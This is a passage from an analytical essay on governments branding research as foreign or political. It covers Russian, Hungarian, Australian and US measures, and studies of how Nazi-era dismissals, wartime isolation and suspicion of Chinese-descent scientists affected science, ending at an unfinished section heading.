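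Russia's foreign-agent law of 2012 applied to organisations that received money from abroad and engaged in political activity. Balmforth (2015), in *Branded 'foreign agent,' Russia's Dynasty Foundation to close*, explains how the ministry decided that Dynasty met both conditions. Zimin funded Dynasty from his own foreign bank accounts, so a Russian's gifts to Russian scientists counted as foreign funding. Dynasty had also supported Liberal Mission, which a former economy minister ran to promote liberal values. The Russian monitoring group OVD-Info lists this support, which had nothing to do with physics, as the ministry's reason for finding political activity.

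The law required Dynasty to mark all its publications "foreign agent", which would probably have ended its work with schools, libraries and state science programmes. Zimin withdrew 435 million roubles ($7.6 million) that he had set aside for grants in 2015. The ministry fined the foundation 300,000 roubles for refusing to register, and in July its board decided to close it. President Putin's spokesman replied that Dynasty could have kept operating under the label. This was legally true, but Dynasty's work with schools depended on head teachers accepting books from a foreign agent. A deputy prime minister criticised the law and 1,500 people protested in Moscow, without effect. The ministry removed Dynasty from the register in May 2020, almost five years after the board's decision.

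A second law, which Putin signed in May 2015, lets the authorities ban a foreign organisation as "undesirable" if they consider it a threat to the country. Russians who take part in its activities risk a fine, and prison if they do so again. In June 2021 the Prosecutor General declared Bard College undesirable. The American liberal arts college had run a joint programme with St Petersburg State University since the 1990s, and the partnership ended. Yale University received the same designation in July 2025. The ban covers the whole institution, so it can put a Russian who collaborates with a Yale chemist at risk as well as one who works with a Yale political scientist.

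### Central European University and gender studies in Hungary

In April 2017 Hungary's parliament amended its higher education law. A university from outside the European Economic Area could now operate in Hungary only if it also taught in its home country and the two governments had an agreement about it. The amendment most threatened Central European University (CEU), though it did not mention CEU by name. The Hungarian-born financier George Soros had founded CEU in 1991. It taught in Budapest under a charter from New York State but had no American campus. The government said it wanted the same rules for everyone, while its politicians attacked CEU as "the Soros university".

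CEU tried to comply by arranging to teach in New York with Bard College. New York State negotiated an agreement with Hungary, but the Hungarian government never signed it. The government did reach an agreement with Maryland for McDaniel College, another American institution with a campus in Budapest. In December 2018 CEU announced that it would move its American degrees to Vienna.

The European Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in October 2020 that both requirements broke EU law. Hungary had argued that they prevented deceptive practices and ensured quality. The judges found that Hungary had not shown a genuine threat, and that a university's ability to meet the treaty requirement depended on the government's political will. They also found that the requirements breached academic freedom, because scholars could lose the institution they needed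 for teaching and research. CEU had announced its move to Vienna almost two years earlier, and it stayed there after the ruling.

In October 2018 the government issued a decree removing gender studies from the list of master's degrees that universities could offer, although enrolled students could finish. Two universities taught it, CEU and the state university ELTE. Officials argued that employers had no demand for the graduates and that the subject was an ideology, not a science. The first reason could be an ordinary budget argument, but ELTE's two-year programme had opened only in 2017, so it had no graduates whose careers anyone could examine. In the second argument, officials rejected the field as ideological more than as foreign. The 2020 judgment did not restore the degree because the case concerned only the 2017 amendment. CEU could still teach the subject under its American accreditation.

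### Ministerial vetoes in Australia

Until 2024, Australia's education minister had the final say over grants from the Australian Research Council, the main public funder of research outside medicine. Expert reviewers ranked the applications and the council recommended the best. In 2017 and 2018 the minister, Simon Birmingham, rejected 11 recommended humanities projects worth A$4.2 million without announcing it. The public found out only when senators questioned officials in October 2018. The projects included a history of men's dress and a study of Soviet cinema in Hollywood. Birmingham replied that most taxpayers would prefer their money to go to other research.

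His successor, Dan Tehan, introduced a national interest test that required applicants to explain in a short statement how their project would benefit Australia. On 24 December 2021 an acting minister, Stuart Robert, vetoed six recommended projects because in his view they did not offer value for money or serve the national interest. Two were about modern China, and another was about climate activism among school students.

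These vetoes were mild compared with the Russian and Hungarian measures. The sums were small, nobody lost an existing post through a ban, and the ministers did not accuse the researchers of disloyalty. An elected minister can also reasonably claim to set priorities for public money, but Birmingham and Robert vetoed individual projects after expert review, on a ground so broad that an applicant could hardly have anticipated or rebutted it. Parliament changed the law in 2024, giving the decision on most research grants to an independent board. The minister can now intervene only on grounds of security, defence or international relations, and must inform Parliament.

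### "Anti-American values" in the US grant order

On 7 August 2025 US President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). The order covers discretionary grants, for which an agency chooses the recipients. Most federal research grants are of this kind. Each agency must appoint a senior official, usually a political appointee, to organise a review of new calls for proposals and of awards before the agency issues them.

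The order requires the reviewing officials to use their own judgement and forbids them to "routinely defer" to anyone else's recommendation. Agencies may keep peer review, but only as advice. Awards must advance the president's policy priorities where applicable. Agencies may not use awards to fund racial preferences, denial that human sex is binary, illegal immigration, or "any other initiatives that compromise public safety or promote anti-American values".

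The order defines eight terms, including "agency" and "grant", but not "anti-American values". Its preamble comes closest to explaining the phrase. There the president complains that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded educators who promoted Marxism and other "anti-American ideologies" in the classroom, "masked as rigorous and thoughtful investigation". This complaint is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, because it denies that the funded work was really research. But "anti-American values" is broader than "Marxism", and an official could apply it to a critical history of American slavery or a survey that finds low trust in the police.

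Much of the order deals with ordinary problems in research funding. The preamble says that outside researchers cannot reproduce many federally funded results, that universities spend too much grant money on overheads, and that complicated applications favour institutions that can afford specialists. Scientists have made all these complaints too. The order also requires at least one expert in the field to review each scientific grant, and it applies only as far as existing law allows. These provisions make the order defensible as administrative reform, but they would work just as well without the clause on American values.

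### The cancelled grants in court

Agencies had begun cancelling grants months before the order, under directives from early 2025 against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and some climate work. Six professors at the University of California sued in June 2025. In July 2026, six agencies filed stipulations in the case describing how they had chosen which grants to cancel. A Los Angeles Times column, *Here are all the ways that Trump has tried to kill U.S. science research* (2026), summarises the stipulations. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had searched applications for phrases such as "health equity" and "scientific evidence", and the NSF had relied partly on a list of disfavoured words from Senator Ted Cruz. The Department of Energy admitted ending 283 grants solely because the recipients were in states that had voted for Kamala Harris and had two Democratic senators,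 though its spokesman still denied that politics had played any part.

A keyword search does not distinguish a political programme from a technical term. The professors' lawyers listed biology projects that they believed the NSF had cut for containing the word "diversity", including a study of how the variety of leaves in water affects the insects that settle there. CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) also describes a $36 million dementia grant that the NIH ended for its focus on diversity, which the first Trump administration had required in grant applications. The NIH restored the grant shortly after CalMatters reported on it.

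In June 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ordered three agencies to reinstate the grants. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her injunction in May 2026, holding that the terminations had probably violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The court accepted that a government may choose which programmes to fund. But it objected that officials had ended individual grants in existing programmes because of the views the recipients seemed to hold, CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports. The administration argued that the ruling would hamper any future government that wanted to fund projects in line with its policies. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, without comment or dissent.

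The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not make it binding on courts elsewhere. The remedy is also limited. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump’s plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit confined the California case to free speech because the Supreme Court had sent claims over cancelled grants in other cases to the Court of Federal Claims.

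Judges in other courts have ruled similarly. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon in New York ruled that the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants was unconstitutional. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to decide which projects counted as DEI. The projects it labelled DEI included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that McMahon rejected the government's argument that any judgement about viewpoints was ChatGPT's and not its own.

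In a case brought by a group of states, Judge Indira Talwani in Boston ruled that agencies may not cancel an existing grant merely because their priorities have changed since they awarded it. But Larson, in *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*, quotes her as adding that agencies remain free to set priorities "before awarding new grants".

Together these rulings protect researchers who already have a grant much better than those applying for one, and the August 2025 order mainly affects new awards. None of the rulings depended on the phrase "anti-American values". A September 2026 lawsuit may do more to clarify the limits on how officials select new projects. According to Truthout's *Don't Be Fooled*, the researchers who brought it allege that the NIH screens applications for 235 disfavoured terms, a claim the court has not yet tested.

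### The proposed grant rule

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees spending for the White House, proposed in May 2026 to turn much of the order into binding regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), political appointees would review awards across the government, and an agency could end a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the proposal repeats the order's wording on "anti-American values". A comment letter published by the California Attorney General (2026) objected that recipients would have to follow undefined political priorities. It was one of almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

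Congress's stopgap spending law of September 2026 prevents OMB from finalising the rule before 11 December. Also in September, the White House considered a separate order that would have let appointees block NIH grants, but backed away within days after Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, objected. Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming* treats the episode as a sign that Congress is using its control of spending to limit such measures. However, the stopgap law does not repeal the August 2025 order, and OMB was still consulting on the rule in November.

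### National Security Presidential Memorandum 7

Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), directs terrorism task forces to investigate political violence and the people and organisations that fund it. It lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads behind the violence.

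Legal action under the memorandum requires a crime, and the memorandum does not make it an offence to hold any of these views. But it also directs the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations" common to violent groups, so that officials can find such groups before they act. Investigators could therefore treat an opinion as a reason to scrutinise someone. The memorandum also orders the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence, directly or indirectly. An organisation can lose its exemption as a result of an audit, as Marquez (2026) explains in *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits*. That would be a severe loss for a foundation that supports research.

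The memorandum does not mention research, and the reported targets so far are mainly advocacy and grant-making organisations. In August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of several left-leaning groups, including Soros's Open Society Foundations. Members of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) demanded an explanation in a letter the following week. They pointed out that federal law forbids senior executive officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. They also noted the IRS chief's testimony that the agency had never acted on the president's statements about his opponents.

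The rulings on research grants offer little guidance here, because they concern how the government spends its own money and not whom it may investigate. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. An organisation would normally have to wait for a specific audit, subpoena or charge to challenge, and some of its donors might have left by then.

### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

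Memorandum 7 also orders investigations of organisations and citizens with close foreign ties who break the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) while supporting domestic terrorism. Congress passed FARA in 1938, largely to expose Nazi propaganda. It applies to anyone who acts at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal and does certain things in the United States on the principal's behalf, such as lobbying officials or trying to sway public opinion on policy. The principal can be a government, a foundation or a private person. The agent must register with the Justice Department, and wilfully failing to do so is a crime. The agent must also disclose the relationship and the money, and label the material it distributes.

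Russian officials have often cited FARA as a model for their own law, but the two laws apply under different conditions. Dynasty qualified as a foreign agent because it had money from abroad and had supported a political group, and the ministry did not need to show that any foreigner was directing it. Under FARA, a foreign grant is not enough, because the recipient must also be acting as the funder's agent. Acting at the funder's "request" can count, so this test is easier to meet than it sounds, and a carelessly worded grant agreement can suggest an agency relationship that does not exist.

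FARA exempts academic and scientific activity only if no "political activities" occur, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. A laboratory that studies soil bacteria with a German grant does not have to register. If an institute uses foreign money to publish research and then campaigns for a law based on it, the institute needs another exemption or must show that it is not a foreign agent. Many nonprofits have relied on an exemption for work that is not directed by a foreign government or political party and does not promote the interests of one. In its last year, the Biden administration proposed a vaguer test that weighs all the circumstances.

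Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has been just as hard to predict. Attorney General Pamela Bondi shelved most of it in February 2025, and Memorandum 7 made it a priority again that September. Yet her December instructions for carrying out the memorandum did not mention FARA. At least five states have passed their own versions of the law since the start of 2025. Most apply only to work for countries they designate as adversaries, but they generally lack the federal exemption for science, so a university could have duties under state law that it does not have under FARA.

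Disclosure of foreign money can still be a legitimate aim, since it lets legislators see who paid for a report they cannot check themselves, without banning the report. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act likewise requires US universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts. The risk increases when officials attach other penalties to the disclosure. Under an executive order of April 2025, compliance with Section 117 may affect whether a university can receive federal grants, according to Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities*.

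In June 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against a 2017 Hungarian law that required civil society groups to register and describe themselves publicly as foreign-supported if they received more than a modest sum from abroad. The judges accepted that transparency about funding can be a legitimate aim, but they rejected the law because it presumed that all foreign money was suspect, regardless of who gave it or how the group used it. Hungary repealed the law in 2021.

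## What exclusion did to science

To estimate how much research was lost to an exclusion, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and in most cases no suitable comparison exists. Nazi Germany is a partial exception because the civil service law of 1933 led to many dismissals in some departments and none in others in the same subject, depending on who happened to work there. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) counts 10 dismissals among Göttingen's 17 mathematicians in 1933 and 1934, and none among the nine at the University of Munich. It was the first of three studies in which the economist Fabian Waldinger used such contrasts to estimate what the dismissals did to German science.

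### Comparing departments

Waldinger's method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that before 1933, 40 percent of the doctoral students in one department published their dissertation in a leading journal, and that after the department lost several professors only 22 percent did. It would be tempting to blame the dismissals for the whole drop of 18 points. But suppose the share also fell from 20 to 16 percent in a department that lost nobody. Something else was then making publication harder for everyone, and the estimated effect of the dismissals is the difference between the two changes:

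(22 − 40) − (16 − 20) = −18 + 4 = −14 percentage points

The first department in this invented example was better to begin with, but that doesn't matter because the method compares changes, not levels. The method assumes that both departments would have changed by the same amount without the dismissals. This needs checking, because the dismissals mostly hit large, strong departments, which might have been changing differently anyway. Waldinger (2009) checked it in *Peer Effects in Science* by pretending that the dismissals had happened in 1930. He found no sign that productivity in the affected departments was already on a different trend.

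The subtraction also removes any harm that affected every department equally. If fear had made all German mathematicians less productive, the estimate would not show it.

### Doctoral students

Waldinger's 2010 study covers all 690 people in his records who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He rated each professor by how often other scientists later cited the professor's articles from 1925 to 1932, then averaged the ratings within each department. The dismissals changed these averages sharply. The government removed about 18 percent of mathematics professors, who had produced about 47 percent of the output, weighted by citations.

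Waldinger then estimated how professors' quality affected their students' careers. He reports the effects for a difference in quality of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a group is spread.

| Outcome for the student | Average in the sample | Effect of professors one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
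| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had work that others cited at least once | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large compared with the averages, and they apply in reverse to students whose department got worse. Waldinger told Times Higher Education that he had ruled out the simpler explanation that each remaining professor had more students.

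The law did not target most of these students. Waldinger could classify few of them as Jewish, and his results did not change when he left those few out. His data also cover only students who finished their degrees. They omit students who gave up mathematics after losing a supervisor, and Jewish students who fled before finishing, whom he puts at about four a year in the later years. The full damage to that generation was therefore probably greater than the table shows.

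### The colleagues who stayed

Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) found no evidence that professors who kept their posts but lost colleagues in their own department published less than those who lost none, even when the lost colleagues were outstanding. The study used data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. The 2009 version reports the same result when it counts only colleagues with the same specialism, such as other theoretical physicists.

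By contrast, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, according to the 2009 version of Waldinger's paper. Scientists who had not written with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years showed no decline. Part of the effect may be the joint papers that the pair could no longer write, although Waldinger found evidence of a further loss. He could not test mathematicians, because they seldom wrote papers together.

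The way established scientists worked helps explain the absence of a local effect. Only about 4 percent of physics papers had two authors on the staff of the same university, and scientists constantly discussed their work by letter. An established physicist in Leipzig could depend more on someone in Berlin than on the person in the next office. Doctoral students, however, depended heavily on the professors at their own university.

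### Lost staff and bombed buildings

The last of the three studies, *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), compared the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing of university buildings. A 10 percent loss of staff lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10 percent loss of buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not last.

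This is compatible with the finding about colleagues, because a department loses the work of the people it dismisses even if everyone else's work is unaffected, and it may not find equally good replacements. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did by far the most harm, because stars attract other successful scientists.

Replacement was also slow. The law had placed many dismissed professors in early retirement, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary for the same chair. In November 1934 the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of 100 chairs were empty, when normal retirements would have left two or three vacant.

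A tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings are not losses of equal value, so the two figures are better evidence of how hard it is to recover from each loss than of which loss is greater. They also do not show that Germany lost its scientific lead because of the dismissals. Scientists at German universities won 27 percent of the Nobel prizes in physics and 42 percent of those in chemistry between 1910 and 1940. Waldinger cites quantitative work that gives the dismissals only a mild role in the later shift to the United States, although popular accounts often attribute it to them.

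### The émigré chemists

Between 1933 and 1941, German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 academic chemists, 26 of whom later worked professionally in the United States. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) used patents to estimate how their arrival affected American chemistry, because chemists patent a large share of their inventions, whereas much of what émigré physicists produced for the atomic bomb was secret.

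The sample covers 166 US patent classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists held patents. Émigrés to the United States had patented in 60 of them, and only other German-speaking academics had in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes than expected from the trend in the others.

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues made a second estimate from the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when American prospects could not have influenced their choice. In the 2013 working paper, this raised the figure from 31 to 71 percent. Their explanation is that antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields in America. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry,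 because he "looked" too Jewish. The size of the effect is rather uncertain given the gap between the two estimates, and the estimated effect shrank when the three economists allowed each patent class to have its own earlier trend.

Most of the increase came from Americans who were new to these fields, many of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already working in these fields did not become noticeably more productive. An influx of foreign scientists can even hurt those already in a field. Moser and her co-authors cite a study by Borjas and Doran which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, possibly because the two groups competed for the same journal space.

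The American gain shows that exclusion can move knowledge as well as destroy it. It does not measure the German loss, because it leaves out the research that émigrés abandoned and the work of scientists who never found another post.

### The loss of foreign contact

A government can also damage research by cutting scientists off from foreign colleagues while leaving them in their jobs, as the Soviet authorities began to do in 1947. The best quantitative evidence comes from the First World War. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the split between scientists in the Allied countries and those in the Central powers, which continued after the war as a boycott of scientists from the Central powers. According to a summary on LSE's blog, journals arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or held them for one side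 only.

The first step was to confirm that fewer ideas were moving between countries. After 1914, scientists cited recent research from abroad less often, especially research from the other camp, and the titles of their papers became less alike. The second step was to compare scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. A French chemist who had built on German results would be in the first group, and one who had built on French results in the second.

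The first group's productivity fell relative to the second's, and its scientists introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as among those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines.

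Both groups lived through the war, so comparing them removes much of the effect of its general disruption. Some may remain, because the fields that depended most on foreign work could have differed in other ways, such as how many of their scientists went into military service. A world war followed by a boycott also isolates scientists much more completely than a rule about where to publish. Still, the result suggests that a country can considerably harm its own science by cutting contact with foreign scientists, and that its best researchers could be harmed most.

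### Why the Soviet losses are harder to estimate

Strunnikov's figures for the aftermath of the 1948 session count the people who lost posts but do not measure the research they would have done. Waldinger's method is difficult to apply here because the ruling against genetics covered the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected Soviet genetics departments for comparison. Soviet genetics could be compared with Soviet chemistry or British genetics, but those fields may already have been developing differently. Publication counts are also hard to interpret because the Academy had closed its foreign-language journals the year before the session. A geneticist who disappeared from international journals might have stopped working or might only have lost the means of publishing abroad.

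Waldinger suggests that his results could help in understanding Stalin's purges of scientists. They should be used cautiously, and if anything they probably understate the damage to Soviet genetics. German mathematicians who lost colleagues could continue with the same mathematics, but Soviet geneticists who kept their jobs after August 1948 usually could not continue working on genetics.

### Separating the label from the losses

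Most of these studies measure what happens when a country loses people or contacts, not what happens when someone calls a kind of research foreign. The 1933 law did not depend on that label, so Waldinger's estimates might have been much the same if Lenard and Stark had never written about Jewish physics.

The available evidence suggests that the label by itself did limited damage to German physics as a whole. Waldinger notes that historians generally agree the German physics movement never had a strong impact on physicists. He also cites Simonsohn's finding that the volume and content of the *Zeitschrift für Physik*, the country's leading physics journal, did not change dramatically up to 1938. This finding is consistent with the movement's small number of appointments, but a journal's contents do not show who decided against entering the field.

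### US scientists of Chinese descent

More recent evidence concerns suspicion of foreign ties in a democracy. The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. Several of its best-known academic cases accused researchers of hiding Chinese funding or appointments rather than spying. Prosecutors dropped one of these cases, against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, in January 2022, and the department ended the initiative a month later. Also from 2018, the National Institutes of Health asked universities about their researchers' undisclosed foreign ties. Both campaigns made ordinary collaboration risky without calling any field of research Chinese, which is closer to the Soviet treatment of foreign contact than to German physics.

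In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) examined the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those who had collaborated with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the NIH inquiries began, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, especially when the measure accounted for how much attention their papers received. The decline was sharper in fields that had received more NIH money and had collaborated more with China. The inquiries may not explain the whole difference, because part of the period overlaps with the pandemic, when China kept its borders closed for unusually long.

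In the winter of 2021–22, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of the 1,304 who answered, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The most worried scientists may have been the most willing to respond, and those who think about leaving do not always go. But affiliations on published papers also showed a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China. Better jobs there probably account for some of the rise.

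Students seem to have reacted too. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, estimate that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019, and that hostility towards China reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent. Much of the period they studied came before the China Initiative, so their estimates are better evidence about the general political climate than about any particular investigation.

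None of the three studies separates the effects of suspicion from those of its practical consequences. A scientist who stops working with a laboratory in Shanghai may be responding to hostile rhetoric, a new disclosure form or the prosecution of a friend.

### Self-censorship after a political attack

In 2003, members of Congress and a conservative advocacy group attacked a list of NIH grants, many for research on sexual behaviour and HIV, as a waste of taxpayers' money. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and surveyed 82.

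About half of those surveyed said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications. About a quarter had dropped whole topics from their research. Four said they had moved to more secure jobs, some of them outside universities. But roughly a tenth said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work.

Of the two main responses, dropping a topic does much more harm to science than rewriting a title. A researcher who rewrites a title can still do the study, just as Soviet engineers kept building computers after they stopped writing the word "memory". When a researcher drops a topic, the study never takes place, and the loss would not appear in records of dismissals or cancelled grants.

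Kempner's sample was small, and she relied on what researchers said about themselves. She had no comparison group, so some of them might have changed topics anyway. The critics had called the research wasteful and immoral, not foreign. Even so, her study isolates the effect of a public attack better than the others do, because nobody on the list had lost a grant.

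## Why some fields and researchers survived

Most German universities kept teaching relativity during the Second World War, and Soviet universities never stopped teaching quantum mechanics, but Soviet students learned hardly any genetics from 1948 until the mid-1960s. The geneticists were right too, so being right does not explain the difference. The scientists who preserved a field generally had help from someone powerful, and most made concessions to get it.

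### The mathematicians' meeting of 1934

Ludwig Bieberbach was secretary of the German mathematicians' association when he published his racial theory of mathematical styles. Harald Bohr, a Danish mathematician, attacked the theory in a newspaper. Bieberbach replied with an open letter calling Bohr a "pest to all international cooperation" and printed it in the association's journal against his co-editors' wishes. When the association met at Pyrmont in September 1934, Bieberbach wanted to change its statutes so that a single Führer would run it. His candidate was Erhard Tornier, an ardent National Socialist.

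The members rejected this plan (Remmert 1999, *Mathematicians at War*). They made Wilhelm Blaschke president for two years and let him appoint the board, a milder form of the same leader principle. They also passed a timid resolution on the quarrel with Bohr, in which they condemned Bohr's article as far as it attacked the new German state but only regretted Bieberbach's letter. Bohr, Hermann Weyl, John von Neumann and Richard Courant resigned from the association. In January 1935, after more quarrels over the statutes and an intervention by the education ministry, Bieberbach and Blaschke both gave up their offices.

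Bieberbach lost partly because he overreached. Gustav Doetsch, a professor in Freiburg, had been willing to make Bieberbach himself permanent president, but cancelled his trip to the Pyrmont meeting when he heard that the candidate was Tornier. The vote there was therefore more against one faction's control than against National Socialism. Bieberbach could still win when the ministry supported him. In 1935 he and his ally there, Theodor Vahlen, forced three German mathematicians off the board of an international journal because it had Jewish editors.

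A few years later, the association moved to exclude its Jewish members to keep its independence. In 1937 the board chose Wilhelm Süss as president, partly because he was a former student of Bieberbach's and might protect the association from him. Bieberbach's faction was planning a rival National Socialist league and used the association's Jewish members as an argument for it. In March 1938 Süss discussed these members with a ministry official, and afterwards he told his colleagues to get rid of Jewish members and "unpleasant émigrés" as soon as possible without attracting attention. He also asked the official to have Issai Schur, a distinguished Jewish algebraist, removed from the board of a leading journal. By December Süss was urging his colleagues to hurry if they wanted to expel the Jewish members before the ministry required it, as the ministry did in January 1939.

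An earlier history, written without full access to the association's papers, described the presidency as merely following orders. Remmert used those papers to show that Süss and his board took the lead. The ministry came to regard Süss as a reliable partner, and in 1944 he obtained a national institute for mathematics at Oberwolfach in the Black Forest. The mathematicians had kept Bieberbach out of power, but they carried out the expulsion he had demanded.

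### The Munich debate of November 1940

Physicists had no comparable vote, because the ministry and the party decided who got a chair. After Wilhelm Müller took over Arnold Sommerfeld's chair in Munich, Wolfgang Finkelnburg, a physicist and party member from Darmstadt, persuaded the Nazi University Teachers League to hold a debate between the two sides. It took place in Munich on 15 November 1940. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a former student of Werner Heisenberg's, was among the defenders of modern physics. Müller and the astronomer Bruno Thüring left early, and the others agreed on five points:

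1. Theoretical physics, with its mathematical tools, is a necessary part of physics.
2. The facts that special relativity summarises are firmly established, although its application to cosmic problems needs more testing.
3. The four-dimensional description of events is a useful mathematical aid, but it does not introduce a new view of space and time.
4. Relativity has nothing to do with a general relativism.
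5. Quantum mechanics is the only known way to calculate what happens in atoms, but physicists should look for a deeper understanding behind the formalism.

The defenders gave up some philosophy and kept the equations. In special relativity, an event has three coordinates of place and one of time. If all observers measure from the same starting event, then the quantity

(ct)² − x² − y² − z²

has the same value for everyone in uniform motion, where c is the speed of light. A physicist who accepts this can do every calculation in special relativity, whatever the third point requires people to believe about space and time. General relativity did less well, since the agreement offered it nothing beyond the doubtful remark about cosmic problems.

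The five points did not mention Einstein. At a second meeting, in Seefeld in the Tyrol in November 1942, physicists agreed that Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and others had laid the foundations of relativity before him. Lorentz and Poincaré had found much of the mathematics, but the physicists were citing this earlier work to make the theory acceptable to antisemites.

Living colleagues lost credit in the same way. In January 1938 the German Physical Society asked Heisenberg who should receive its Planck Medal. He proposed Pascual Jordan, writing that Jordan had contributed at least as much to quantum mechanics as Max Born. He added that it was "not possible" to give the medal to Born, who was "non-Aryan" and had emigrated to Britain. Hoffmann and Walker point out that Heisenberg did not need to mention that Jordan was an enthusiastic National Socialist. Jordan shared the medal in 1943,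 and Born did not receive it until 1948.

### Letters to Himmler and Göring

Ludwig Prandtl, the aerodynamics expert who defended Heisenberg to Heinrich Himmler in 1938, had access to Nazi leaders that few theorists had. He sat next to Himmler at an aeronautical academy's banquet that March and brought up the attacks on theoretical physicists. He waited to write until July, when he thought Himmler would be less busy with the annexation of Austria. *Ludwig Prandtl* (Vogel-Prandtl, 2014) also prints Prandtl's April 1941 letter to Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. Prandtl told Göring that physicists trained without theory could become good "underlings" but never leaders, because they could not calculate in advance whether a new design would work. He enclosed an eight-page explanation of theoretical physics and suggested that Göring consult two physicists in industry, Carl Ramsauer of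 the electrical company AEG and Georg Joos of the optical company Zeiss. Both were well chosen, because their firms needed trained physicists and neither man held one of the disputed chairs.

Vogel-Prandtl was Prandtl's daughter, and her account is affectionate. Her version of the 1938 letter includes his statement that Einstein was first class as a physicist, but omits the insults to Einstein and other Jewish researchers that Hoffmann and Walker quote. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization also acknowledges "clear anti-Semitic rhetoric" in the correspondence.

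Ramsauer became president of the German Physical Society and continued the campaign. In January 1942 he sent the education minister a long memorandum, though he intended it for the armed forces and the armaments ministry. He warned that Germany had lost its lead in physics to the United States, and blamed low budgets, the neglect of theory and appointments not based on performance. Hentschel (1996), in *Carl Ramsauer*, translates a paper of the same date in which Ramsauer rebutted the claim that modern theoretical physics was a product of the Jewish spirit. Yet in the memorandum he called the struggle against "the Jew Einstein" justified. When he published the memorandum after the war, he removed such language without telling his readers.

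The historian Alan Beyerchen, whom Vogel-Prandtl quotes, dates the Göring organisation's support for the physicists to the summer of 1942. This was more than a year after the Munich debate, so the military argument probably did more to complete the defeat of the German physics movement than to cause it. Müller kept his chair until the end of the war.

According to *Physicists in times of war*, Jordan instead hoped to convince party leaders that relativity and quantum theory were the best antidote to Bolshevik materialism. He failed because the party already considered these theories incompatible with its antisemitism. Officials had no reason to let him revise their ideology, even though they had reason to care whether physics could help build aircraft.

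A field's usefulness also did little to protect individuals the regime wanted to exclude. Fritz Haber, the inventor of the ammonia process, had led Germany's chemical weapons programme in the First World War. In 1933 he resigned when the government ordered him to dismiss the Jewish members of his institute, and he died in exile the next year. When Max Planck organised a memorial ceremony for him in 1935, the education ministry told professors not to attend.

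### The Soviet physics conference of 1949

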